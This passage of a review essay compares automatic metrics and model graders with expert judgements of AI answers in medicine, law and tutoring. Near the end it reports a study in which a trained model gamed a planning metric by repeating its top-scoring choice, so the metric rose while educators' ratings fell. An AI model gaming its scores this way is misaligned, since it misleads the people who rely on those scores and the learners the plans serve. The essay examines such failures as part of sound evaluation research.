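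The pilot also shows that model graders do not always beat similarity scores. BERTScore correlated slightly better with relevance than Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, and clearly better with coherence. The graders were also unreliable at catching factual errors. Mistral Small and a second grader each found only two of the nine hallucinations that the experts had found in one model's summaries. In another case, a grader overlooked a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record gave 36.6 °C.

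BERTScore does better on the Chinese part of MORQA, perhaps because of what the rater had to judge. One person with Chinese medical training, who was not in practice, rated whether each answer was factually consistent with the references, which is closer to what a similarity score measures than an independent opinion would be. BERTScore's average correlation was 0.39 for skin questions, level with the best graders, and 0.36 for questions from online consultations, compared with about 0.30 for the graders. For wounds, however, it was 0.12, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o, so the rating task can't be the whole explanation. Yim and colleagues suggest that shorter answers helped the similarity scores on the other two sets.

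A reference can also contain facts that the model's input doesn't support. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reports that most facts in physicians' discharge summaries had no identifiable support in the model's input. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with how well the output matched these unsupported facts and 0.10 with how well it matched the supported ones. A high ROUGE-L score may therefore partly reflect successful guesses about what the physician wrote.

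### Whole systems

The best evidence for similarity scores concerns their use in ranking systems. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) collected 2,800 answers from 28 systems to 100 questions about hospital stays. In one question, a relative of an 88-year-old woman who had hit her head asked whether the woman had needed the antibiotics she received. The systems had an excerpt from the clinical notes, which mentioned pneumonia, and had to answer in fewer than 75 words.

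Three medical students rated every answer on whether it answered the question (yes, partially or no), whether it used the evidence in the notes, and whether it used general medical knowledge. Soni and Demner-Fushman then ranked the systems by these ratings and by each automatic score. The ranking by whether the systems answered the question had a Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the BERTScore ranking and 0.44 with the ROUGE-1 ranking, when both scores used clinicians' answers as references. Combining the students' ratings in a different way gave correlations of 0.52 and 0.41.

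The abstract says that the automatic rankings "closely matched" the expert ones, which seems to overstate the agreement. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.56 means that BERTScore puts 78 per cent of the pairs of systems in the same order as the experts do. The 28 systems form 378 pairs, so about 83 are in the opposite order. That is far better than chance and good enough to discard the weakest systems, but not to choose between two similar ones.

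The correlations depended heavily on the choice of reference. When the researchers compared answers with the important sentences in the clinical notes instead of the clinicians' answers, BLEU's correlation with the ratings for answering the question was about −0.39. Systems often lost marks for rephrasing the notes without addressing what the patient had asked, so rewarding resemblance to the notes partly reversed the ranking. The same comparison worked much better for use of evidence, where BLEU's correlation was between 0.31 and 0.44 and that of SARI, another word-overlap score, was between 0.55 and 0.66. Evaluators therefore need to know in advance which reference and which score suit the quality they want to measure. A wrong answer can also get full marks for answering the question, because that criterion requires only a full, direct and explicit answer. Factual errors count under the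 other two criteria.

All the correlations in the hospital study are at the system level, and Soni and Demner-Fushman consider the metrics more reliable for comparing systems than for judging single answers. The same is true of their human ratings. The students agreed only moderately about whether an answer addressed the question (Fleiss' kappa of 0.35), but a ranking of the systems based on one rating per answer was close to the ranking based on all three (Kendall correlation of 0.96). This is because errors in individual ratings largely cancel out over 100 questions, as a similarity score's random errors also do.

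The difference between single answers and whole systems largely reconciles the studies. Zhao and colleagues list the average scores of the six models they tested, so the hospital study's comparison can be repeated with their figures. The Kendall correlation with the physicians' ranking is about 0.53 for both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, 0.4 for BLEU and 0.2 for METEOR. BERTScore did about as well as in the hospital study, but Zhao and colleagues concluded that the similarity rankings did not consistently match the experts'. The two papers disagree partly about what counts as a good match. Zhao and colleagues also had a better method for comparison, as the GPT-4 and GPT-4o graders reached correlations between 0.87 and 1. However, with only six models, a random ranking would reach 0.53 about one time in ten.

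Two other comparisons of whole models support the same conclusion. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) tests short medical answers in Arabic. Across models, the Spearman correlation with human judgement was 0.72 for BERTScore and 0.98 for a model grader. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* gives averages for six summarising models, and BERTScore ranks them in the same order as the experts' relevance ratings, except for a tie at the top. The expert averages match those in the pilot by Vasilev and colleagues but appear under different model names, so one of the papers has probably mislabelled them.

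Averaging scores over many answers removes only errors that cancel out, so it doesn't help when a metric barely reacts to reversed conclusions. *MedMeta* (2026) asks models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies), either from the correct sources or from negated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average BERTScore of 0.855 with the correct sources and 0.845 with the negated ones. For Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, the average was higher with the negated sources, at 0.845 against 0.840. A system that gets the evidence backwards could therefore score about as well as one that gets it right.

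Similarity scores can also misrank doctors and models. Yim and colleagues scored one doctor's answer to each wound question against the other doctors' answers, then scored GPT-4o's answers against all the doctors' answers. In English, BERTScore was 0.66 for both, while human raters gave the doctors 0.98 and GPT-4o 0.86. In Chinese, ROUGE-L was 0.23 for the doctors and 0.50 for GPT-4o, while human raters gave them 0.98 and 0.66. GPT-4o had the advantage of an extra reference to match, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The 28 hospital systems all used language models and wrote short answers to the same instructions, so differences in style may have affected their similarity scores less.

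### What a low correlation can show

A low correlation doesn't always mean that a score is useless. It may mean that the answers were all about equally good. Suppose a score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of q and the errors have one of e, the correlation between score and quality is

r = q / √(q² + e²)

With q and e both equal to 1, r is 0.71. If the quality of the answers varies only a quarter as much and the score's errors stay the same, r falls to 0.24. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which examines translations of the ancient physician Galen, makes the same point and adds that evaluators are unlikely to know in advance how much quality varies.

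In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) had models summarise cases for tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists discuss a patient's treatment, and predict the boards' recommendations. They used five sets of records from the United States and Germany, and oncologists and other medical raters scored the results from 1 to 5. For case descriptions from one regional cancer centre, no automatic measure, including the model graders, had an average correlation with these ratings above 0.08. But 91 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5, so there was very little difference in quality to detect.

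The same centre's recommendations were much harder for the models, whose marks averaged around 2. The best grader reached 0.52 on them and ROUGE 0.24. Different people rated the recommendations, so the wider range of quality may not fully explain the improvement. The graders improved far more than ROUGE did, which suggests that ROUGE has a weakness the graders don't share.

The ratings can also be wrong. One oncologist at the centre wrote a reference summary that placed a patient's cancer in the upper lobe of the right lung. The model's summary placed it in the left lung, but the oncologist still gave it 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A metric that penalised the difference would have correlated less well with the ratings. Another oncologist gave full marks to a summary much less detailed than their own. Thirteen oncologists rated these cases, and a grader's average correlation with the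 individual oncologists ranged from −0.08 to 0.43.

The tumour board study also proposes a score called TBFact, which compares facts instead of words. A language model extracts facts from the answer and the reference, such as a treatment with its date and the part of the body treated, and checks whether the other text supports each one. A fact earns a full point if everything is supported and half a point if the main event is supported but a detail isn't. TBFact is the F1 score calculated from these points. It correlated better than ROUGE with the overall ratings in six of seven comparisons, and for recommendations its average correlations were between 0.23 and 0.50. The graders did better than TBFact on all three sets of recommendations. One weakness of TBFact is that radiotherapy to the wrong side of the body could still earn half a point.

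Yim and colleagues tried checking the facts against the patient's record instead of the reference, which would save oncologists from writing one. The correlation for recommendations at a German hospital fell from 0.23 to 0.02. One model scored 0.61 by this method and 0.17 against the reference, because most of what it wrote had some support in the record but wasn't what the board had recommended.

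Most of these studies also used old or small models. The six models in the rare-disease comparison had at most 14 billion parameters, and the LiveQA answers predate modern chatbots. Newer models probably make fewer gross errors, which would narrow the range of answer quality and could lower the correlations further. Today's graders are also stronger than GPT-4o, so their advantage over similarity scores may have grown.

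Similarity scores can correlate weakly with physicians' ratings even when an older model makes many errors. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues tested ten metrics in 2024 on diagnoses that ChatGPT-3.5 had drawn from hospital notes. Medical reviewers found only 76 per cent of the diagnoses plausible. ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.11 with the reviewers' accuracy scores. The best metric, a version of BERTScore built on a large medical vocabulary, reached 0.19, and several others had negative correlations.

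A low correlation with physicians' ratings counts most against a score when another method correlates well with the same ratings, as in the rare-disease study. A score can also correlate highly with the ratings and still misjudge a dangerous answer. If a score ranks 100 answers exactly as a physician does, except that it puts the worst answer, the only dangerous one, first instead of last, the Spearman correlation is still 0.94.

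## Automatic scores compared with lawyers' grades

Much of what a lawyer checks in an answer doesn't show in its wording. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. One compares each sentence with the matching part of the contract. Another starts with what the answer should contain, so if a clause has five exceptions, the answer must mention all five. A third opens every citation and then searches the contract for key words to find anything the answer missed.

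Statutes and cases need more checking than a contract. They must exist, still be in force, apply in the client's jurisdiction, carry enough weight and support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests the first two as separate skills. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) ranks sources by weight, placing constitutions and statutes above regulations, regulations above cases, and binding authority above persuasive authority. When 15 models cited provisions on Colombian law, a model grader found that 45 per cent of the provisions were real but wrong for the claim and under 2 per cent were invented.

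Legal exams also grade the reasoning behind an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tests models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which required a draft ruling to state the exact legal basis, explain how the facts met or failed each condition, present both sides' positions and reach a reasoned conclusion. Brazil's bar exam is just as strict. Candidates earn nothing for merely citing a provision, according to *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025).

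### Applying a rule to facts

German lawyers call the step-by-step application of a legal rule to facts "subsumption". *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps, which also apply to the case of the tenant with the stained carpet. Suppose a landlord may deduct money for damage but not for ordinary wear, and the tenant spilled coffee in the sixth year of the tenancy.

1. State what to test (*Obersatz*): the landlord may keep part of the deposit if the stain goes beyond ordinary wear.
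2. Define the term (*Definition*): ordinary wear is deterioration from normal use of a home.
3. Connect the facts to the definition (*Subsumtion*): people drink coffee in their living rooms, and in six years somebody will spill some.
4. State the result (*Ergebnis*): the stain is ordinary wear, so the landlord must return the money.

The landlord's lawyer can reach the opposite result from the same rule and facts, by arguing that normal use of a carpet means walking on it and putting furniture on it. On this view a spill is an accident, and the tenant could have cleaned it up before it set. Neither lawyer has made a mistake. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hard legal questions as having "no ground truth" against which to test an answer.

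In the *BenGER* marking scheme, the result is worth 20 points out of 100, and a solution can earn nearly all of them with a different result from the reference if the argument is sound. If an early step is wrong, graders mark the later steps as though it were right, to avoid punishing the same mistake twice. Doctrinal knowledge and the application of rules to facts are worth 15 points each, so a grader can record that a solution reached the right result by bad reasoning. Nagl and colleagues found that this was rare but did happen, and that some solutions reached the wrong result after sound reasoning.

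A similarity score cannot make these allowances. A solution that skips the third step can still share most of the reference's vocabulary. One wrong word also lowers the score only slightly, as with the missing "not" in the aspirin example. If the reference is "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days", changing "must" to "may" removes the tenant's right to the money but leaves ROUGE-1 at 0.89. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of 22 metrics, many of which failed even simple tests with identical or unrelated sentences, and notes that none of them focuses on legal meaning.

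### German exam solutions

All this suggests that similarity scores should agree poorly with legal graders. On German exam cases, however, they agree rather well.

Nagl and colleagues had people grade 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use it, and one by a language model, so only 15 of the 30 "human" solutions are purely human work. Three graders from a group of five marked each solution without knowing where it came from. The five were closer in profile to law students around their first state exam than to experienced lawyers. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the average grade and each similarity score.

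| | 30 human solutions | 15 model solutions | All 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BERTScore | not computed | 0.59 | not computed |

These correlations are far higher than those for word overlap in the medical studies, but they are imprecise. If the 45 solutions count as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.51 to 0.82. For BERTScore, with 15 solutions, the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.85, so these figures can't show that counting words works better than BERTScore.

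Nagl and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the way German law students write. Exam solutions follow the four steps and cite the same provisions, so good ones share many phrases with the reference. Their other results fit this explanation. ROUGE's correlation with a language model grader's marks was 0.69 on language models' solutions to the same 15 cases, but only 0.25 on 531 short questions that call for a yes or no and a brief reason. The wide range of quality on the exam cases probably also raised the correlations, as the best system passed all 15 and the weakest passed three.

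Length also explains some of the correlation with human grades, which Nagl and colleagues report weakens, but doesn't disappear, after they control for it. METEOR seems especially sensitive to length. On a larger set of 581 published exam cases, its ranking of the twelve systems matches their order by average word count, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the model grader put first, comes sixth by METEOR, behind five systems that wrote more.

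Another possible explanation is that the grading favoured solutions worded like the reference. Nagl and colleagues tested their model grader, GPT-5.4-mini, for this by subtracting the average human grade from the model's grade for each solution and correlating the difference with the solution's word overlap with the reference. The correlations were negative, between −0.43 and −0.54, so compared with the human graders, the model gave too little credit to solutions that resembled the reference.

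This makes it unlikely that the model grader favours the reference's style more than people do, but people may favour it too. The human graders also marked against the reference, so they could easily have been more lenient towards solutions that followed it. A model grader that used a narrower range of marks than the humans would also produce the negative correlations, even if style didn't affect its marks. Grades from people who hadn't seen the reference would be a better test.

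The model grader's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the human grades, hardly better than METEOR's 0.72. On the 15 model solutions, METEOR did better, at 0.78 against 0.64, though chance could explain the gap with so few solutions. For timed exam answers in a fixed format, word overlap seems to be a decent signal that takes little compute. It would probably stop being one if students or developers knew about it, because they could easily copy stock phrases and write more.

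Similarity scores can also rank whole systems well on these exams. On the 581 published cases, the BERTScore ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the model grader's. But these scores can badly misrank a single system. On the short questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest average ROUGE and BERTScore of the twelve systems, and Llama 4 has the highest. By the model grader's marks, Sonnet is third and Llama is ninth. Sonnet wrote by far the longest answers, averaging 167 words, which probably lowered its precision.

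The Colombian results fall in between. Average BERTScores for the 15 models range only from 0.699 to 0.717, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the score does little to distinguish models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much weaker Qwen2.5 72B both get 0.712, while model graders that compared their answers with the reference gave them 0.447 and 0.340 for correctness. BERTScore still ranks the models somewhat as correctness does, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.68 between the published averages. This correlation may be slightly inflated, because a quarter of the correctness score is a measure of similarity in meaning.

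Manrique and colleagues also had a model rate how directly each answer addresses the question, regardless of whether it is right. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest average rating. Across 11,055 answers, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.08 with correctness, which is bad for clients who can't check the law, because they have little to judge an answer by except whether it sounds relevant. Models also gave the correctness marks, but a legal expert and two students blind-scored 323 decisions by a separate model grader, and their ranking of the models was close to that grader's (Spearman correlation of 0.88).

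### LeMAJ: checking an answer point by point

Questions about contracts are a harder test for similarity scores, because the answers have no exam template to follow. Enguehard and colleagues, who work at the legal AI company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, built a grader that copies what the four lawyers said they do. A language model receives the contract, the question and the answer, with no need for a reference answer. It splits the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information, and gives each one a label:

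- incorrect, if it contains an error or something invented
- irrelevant, if it is true but doesn't bear on the question
- correct, if it is both true and relevant

The model then adds any important point that the answer left out and labels it missing. Three formulas turn the labels into scores:

Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

Recall = correct / (correct + missing)

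The relevance score is the F1 of precision and recall.

In one example, the question is about the payment terms in a services contract. The answer says that the terms depend on a schedule in another document, that the customer must pay an invoice within 45 days, and that an order form may set different terms. LeMAJ labels the first two points correct and the third irrelevant. It also lists one point as missing, that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. Correctness is therefore 2/2, and precision, recall and relevance are each 2/3.

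A customer whose order form says 14 days would probably consider the third point relevant, which shows that deciding what is relevant depends heavily on judgement. Like similarity scores, the formulas give minor and serious errors the same weight, so a wrong postal address counts as much as a wrong limit on the supplier's liability. Because precision leaves out incorrect points, a false statement doesn't lower the relevance score.

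Enguehard and colleagues compared LeMAJ with similarity scores on two sets of questions. One has nearly 1,000 questions about Robin AI's private collection of contracts. The other has 150 questions about twelve contracts from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks, plus 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers wrote. Legal experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for relevance. The table gives the Pearson correlations between each method's scores and the experts' ratings.

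| | Correctness, private | Correctness, LegalBench | Relevance, private | Relevance, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

LeMAJ does better in every column, even though the similarity scores used reference answers. The 0.70 calls for some caution because the LegalBench set included 20 planted errors. More than 90 per cent of the answers were typically fully correct, and the planted errors added some of the variety in quality that the private set lacked. These errors may also have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. But the similarity scores did poorly even with the same 20 errors in the set.

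LeMAJ's rounded correctness scores also matched the experts' ratings for 95 per cent of the private answers, but a grader that gave every answer full marks would match them more than 90 per cent of the time.

The experts' own disagreement limits what any grader can achieve on relevance. On the LegalBench questions, two experts gave the same rating for correctness 77 per cent of the time when they rated whole answers, and 88 per cent when they rated separate data points. For relevance, agreement rose only from 53 to 54 per cent. Splitting an answer apparently helps lawyers agree on correctness but not on relevance. Of LeMAJ's 212 labelling mistakes, only 34 arose because it had divided the answer differently from the experts.

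Enguehard and colleagues suggest using LeMAJ to decide which answers lawyers don't need to read, and estimate that this could save up to half of the review time on the private contracts. A firm considering this would want to know how many wrong answers would go unreviewed, which a correlation doesn't measure. Outsiders can't easily work out that number themselves, because Robin AI has released its data points only for part of LegalBench.

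### DeCE: accuracy and coverage

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, developed DeCE to evaluate answers to legal research questions that depend on statutes and cases. One of its 224 questions is what counts as a good enough reason in Florida to get more time to serve a complaint (formally deliver it to the other side). Attorneys wrote a reference answer to each question, divided into "required" information, which an answer must contain, and "helpful" information, which is supporting case law.

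DeCE uses a language model to make two separate comparisons with the reference. For precision, it splits the model's answer into claims and counts the share that the reference supports. For recall, it turns the required information into a list of criteria and counts the share that the answer meets. If an answer makes ten claims, of which the reference supports five, and meets all four criteria, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The main combined score gives recall more weight:

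F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

This comes to 0.83. An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 would get only 0.56.

The reason to automate this is to save experts' time. Yu and colleagues estimate that a legal expert needs about 45 minutes to check one answer thoroughly, including its citations, its reasoning and whether the law applies. At that rate, checking five models' answers to all 224 questions would take 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. So the researchers had four experienced US legal experts check a sample of 100 answers for precision and recall, with only one expert checking each answer. The experts also gave each of GPT-4o's answers to the 224 questions an overall mark from 0 to 4. The table compares the automatic scores with both kinds of judgement.

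| | Pearson correlation with experts' F2 | Pearson correlation with experts' overall mark |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Single mark from a model grader | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| DeCE's F2 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the first column, where DeCE is far ahead. But the experts in that column judged precision and recall separately, as DeCE does, which gives it an advantage. When the experts rated the answer as a whole, DeCE did worse than a model grader that gave a single mark, and its lead over ROUGE-L was modest. Using F2 also helps DeCE, because F2 gives more weight to recall. Yu and colleagues say they chose this weighting partly because DeCE agrees with experts better on recall (0.80) than on precision (0.69). GPTScore, an older model-based method, did just as well as DeCE on precision.

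Only one expert graded each answer, so we don't know how closely two experts would have agreed. Thomson Reuters has also kept the questions private, so other researchers can't check the results on the same data. The method still seems useful for finding what is missing from an answer. It agreed with experts most closely on omissions, where GPTScore reached only 0.56.

Precision is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median was about 0.42, so the reference supported fewer than half of the claims in a typical answer. Yet a model grader rated 71 per cent of Gemini's answers "excellent", which requires them to be fully correct. Many of the unsupported claims were probably true but absent from the reference. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that answers can lose marks this way for citing valid authorities, and propose accepting cases that establish the same rule. Their experts made a similar correction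 to a criterion that required one of two named Massachusetts cases, adding "or another relevant case" on the same principle. In all, they changed 12 per cent of the 979 model-written criteria.

Neither method looks up the current law. LeMAJ compares an answer with the contract, so an accurate summary of a clause gets full marks even if a new statute has made the clause unenforceable. DeCE's scores reflect any outdated law in its reference, and they do not measure the quality of the argument. A lawyer still has to read an answer to judge whether it would hold up against the other side's reply.

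## Judging whether an answer helps someone learn

A teaching answer should help the pupil do the task alone next time. A tutor who just gives the pupil the reference solution may score highest on similarity to it but teach the least.

### Three replies to one mistake

Suppose a pupil solving 3(x + 2) = 21 writes 3x + 2 = 21, then 3x = 19, then x = 19/3. In the first line, the pupil mistakenly multiplied only the x by 3, and not the 2. The reference solution is "Multiply both terms in the bracket by 3 to get 3x + 6 = 21. Subtract 6 to get 3x = 15. Divide by 3 to get x = 5." The table compares three possible replies with this solution, counting numbers as words and ignoring signs such as + and =.

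| | Reply | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | The reference solution, word for word | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong diagnosis | "Your bracket is right, but you must add 2 to get 3x = 23. Divide by 3 to get x = 23/3." | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Hint | "Look again at your first line. The 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, so what happens to the 2?" | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The hint is probably the most useful, because it shows the pupil where to look and leaves the correction to them. The wrong diagnosis treats the line with the mistake as correct and changes a step that was right, so the pupil may end up with two misconceptions instead of one. It still scores twice as high as the hint because of phrases like "divide by 3 to get x". The full solution has some value, since a careful pupil could compare it with their own work line by line, but a less careful one will just copy x = 5.

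Using a tutor's hint as the reference doesn't solve the problem. The reference could be another good hint, "Put your answer back into the original equation. What do you get?" (The pupil would get 25 instead of 21.) Against that reference, the hint in the table has a ROUGE-1 of 0.19 and the wrong diagnosis has 0.18. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a test of AI maths tutors, notes more generally that no single reply is best at each turn, which makes scores like BLEU and BERTScore noisy.

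Text-similarity scores are also unreliable for real feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Models for Automated Code Review Feedback* (2026), a model's comments on students' programs had a BERTScore of 0.84, but human checkers found only 20 to 26 per cent of them accurate. *MMTutorBench* (2025), which tests maths tutoring with images, reports a correlation of about 0.25 between BLEU and experts' scores, compared with 0.73 for a model grader using a rubric.

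### How people rate tutors' replies

The alternative is to ask people whether a reply does what a good tutor would. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) combined several earlier rating schemes into eight questions. Four ask whether the reply identifies the mistake, locates it, gives guidance and makes the next step clear. Kochmar and colleagues later used these four as their criteria. The other four ask whether the reply reveals the answer, fits what the pupil said, has an encouraging tone and sounds human. Raters answer most of the questions with "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

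Maurya and colleagues used these questions to build MRBench, a set of 192 maths dialogues that each end with a pupil's mistake or confusion. Human tutors and seven language models wrote 1,596 replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that got the best possible rating.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | Expert tutors | Novice tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the mistake | 94 | 94 | 76 | 43 |
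| Locates it | 84 | 84 | 63 | 17 |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 81 | 53 | 91 | 80 |
| Gives good guidance | 77 | 76 | 67 | 12 |
| Makes the next step clear | 74 | 46 | 76 | 2 |

GPT-4 was as good as any model at finding mistakes, but it gave away the answer in 47 per cent of its replies, which often left the pupil with nothing to do. The novices, whose replies cover only 60 of the dialogues, rarely revealed the answer but gave little help. They typically replied that the pupil had made a good try.

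Surprisingly, Llama found and located more mistakes than the expert tutors. Llama may have been better at this, but the questions may also favour replies that state everything explicitly. The hint about the bracket never states that there is a mistake, so a strict rater could give it only "to some extent" for finding one. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) also found that the better models came close to an expert tutor's average rating. The expert's biggest advantage was in making the next step clear.

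The raters agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on the 40 dialogues that two people rated. However, they were computer science graduates, and Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience because they thought raters only needed to understand school maths and take a pupil's point of view. In 132 of the 192 dialogues, the pupil was also a language model. The ratings therefore show whether a reply looks like good tutoring to an educated adult, and Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not measure learning.

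### Which qualities are hardest to score

Kochmar and colleagues enlarged the collection to 491 dialogues for their 2025 competition. More than 50 teams built automatic scorers to predict the human ratings. The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes", "to some extent" and "no", so a scorer can't do well without predicting the rarer labels correctly. The last column shows the accuracy of a scorer that gives every reply the most common label.

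| | Best macro F1 | Best accuracy | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the mistake | 0.72 | 88% | 74% |
| Locating it | 0.60 | 77% | 58% |
| Giving guidance | 0.58 | 71% | 53% |
| Making the next step clear | 0.71 | 76% | 49% |

Guidance was the hardest to score. A scorer has to judge whether the advice is correct, whether it is relevant to the pupil's mistake and whether it gives too much away. Accuracy was highest, at 88 per cent, for judging whether a reply found the mistake, partly because most replies did. That is only 14 points better than giving every reply the same label, while the gain for the next step is 27 points.

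The middle label, "to some extent", caused much of the difficulty. Every team mislabelled the same four replies, and three of those belonged under that label. When Kochmar and colleagues merged it with "yes", the best macro F1 scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.92, though choosing between two labels is also easier. The human raters did not always agree with each other (Fleiss' kappa was about 0.65), so some of the labels the scorers had to predict were debatable.

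The scorers also made mistakes on ambiguous questions. In the hardest dialogue, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The pupil calculated 6, 9 and 3, then objected that these numbers weren't the same. Some tutors told the pupil that 6, 9 and 3 was right, while the human expert replied that the answer should be 18. Most of the teams' predictions about these replies were wrong on all four criteria.

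The competition also asked teams to identify which model or person had written each reply, and the best system reached a macro F1 of 0.97. If tutors are this easy to recognize by their style, a scorer trained on these ratings could partly learn which tutors usually do well instead of how to judge each reply.

Work from 2026 finds a similar order of difficulty. For *EduFair-Bench* (2026), three people rated 180 replies in maths, physics and chemistry dialogues. They agreed perfectly on tone and on whether the tutor recognised a mistake (Krippendorff's alpha of 1.00), and less on step-by-step support and a clear next step (0.81 each). A model grader also agreed with people least on those two. These alpha values are probably inflated, because the raters had refined their instructions over four rounds of discussing the same dialogues. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than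 Experts Themselves* (2026), the Spearman correlation between a model's scores and experienced tutors' ratings was 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was.

Automatic scoring becomes riskier when developers train a tutor to score well. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) had models plan five activities for a described learner, making choices such as the difficulty of the content and the amount of support. Their metric rated each choice separately against the learner's situation at the start, then averaged the results. Training raised the average for the weakest plans from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average rating by 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans came from the trained model, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choice in all five activities.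 The metric couldn't account for the fact that a learner who has finished one activity usually needs something different next.

### Testing students without the tutor

The most direct way to find out whether a tutor helps students learn is to test them without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version that had input from teachers and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only the textbook and their notes. All three groups then sat an exam without AI.

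| Compared with the control group | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Judged by practice grades alone, both chatbots would have seemed a great success. According to The Hechinger Report, students with the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer, and the chatbot's errors may also have contributed to their poor exam results. The hint version also included input from teachers, which may partly explain why it avoided the harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, which is a reason not to rely on their own ratings of a tutor.

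*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a milder version of this result in a university course on mathematical proofs. Students randomly given earlier access to AI support scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others. On the midterm, taken without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others averaged 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other trials have found clear benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that a single study session raised test scores by about one standard deviation without AI, and by roughly a quarter more with it. Some of the gain remained a week later. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores on it. The results may differ from those of the Turkish trial partly because of the task, since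 a chatbot can do a practice problem for a student but can't read an explanation for them.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning mostly with supervised exams on paper. Instructor-designed AI tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a similar effect, 0.33, for an AI tutor compared with the usual revision for school science exams in England. However, 31 per cent of the pupils never took the final test, and the control group had more dropouts, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

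AI help has also compared well with human help. For *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only ChatGPT's help produced a significantly larger learning gain than no help, although the difference between ChatGPT and the tutors was not significant. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) compared human tutors with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, against 60.7 per cent for pupils with human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 pupils, so it is stronger evidence that LearnLM did at least as well as the human tutors than that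 it did better.

### When ratings and test results differ

Raters who penalise a tutor for revealing answers would probably have preferred the hint version in the Turkish trial to the plain chatbot, and the exam results match that ranking. But ratings have no control group, so they could not have shown that the hint version was no more help in the exam than a textbook.

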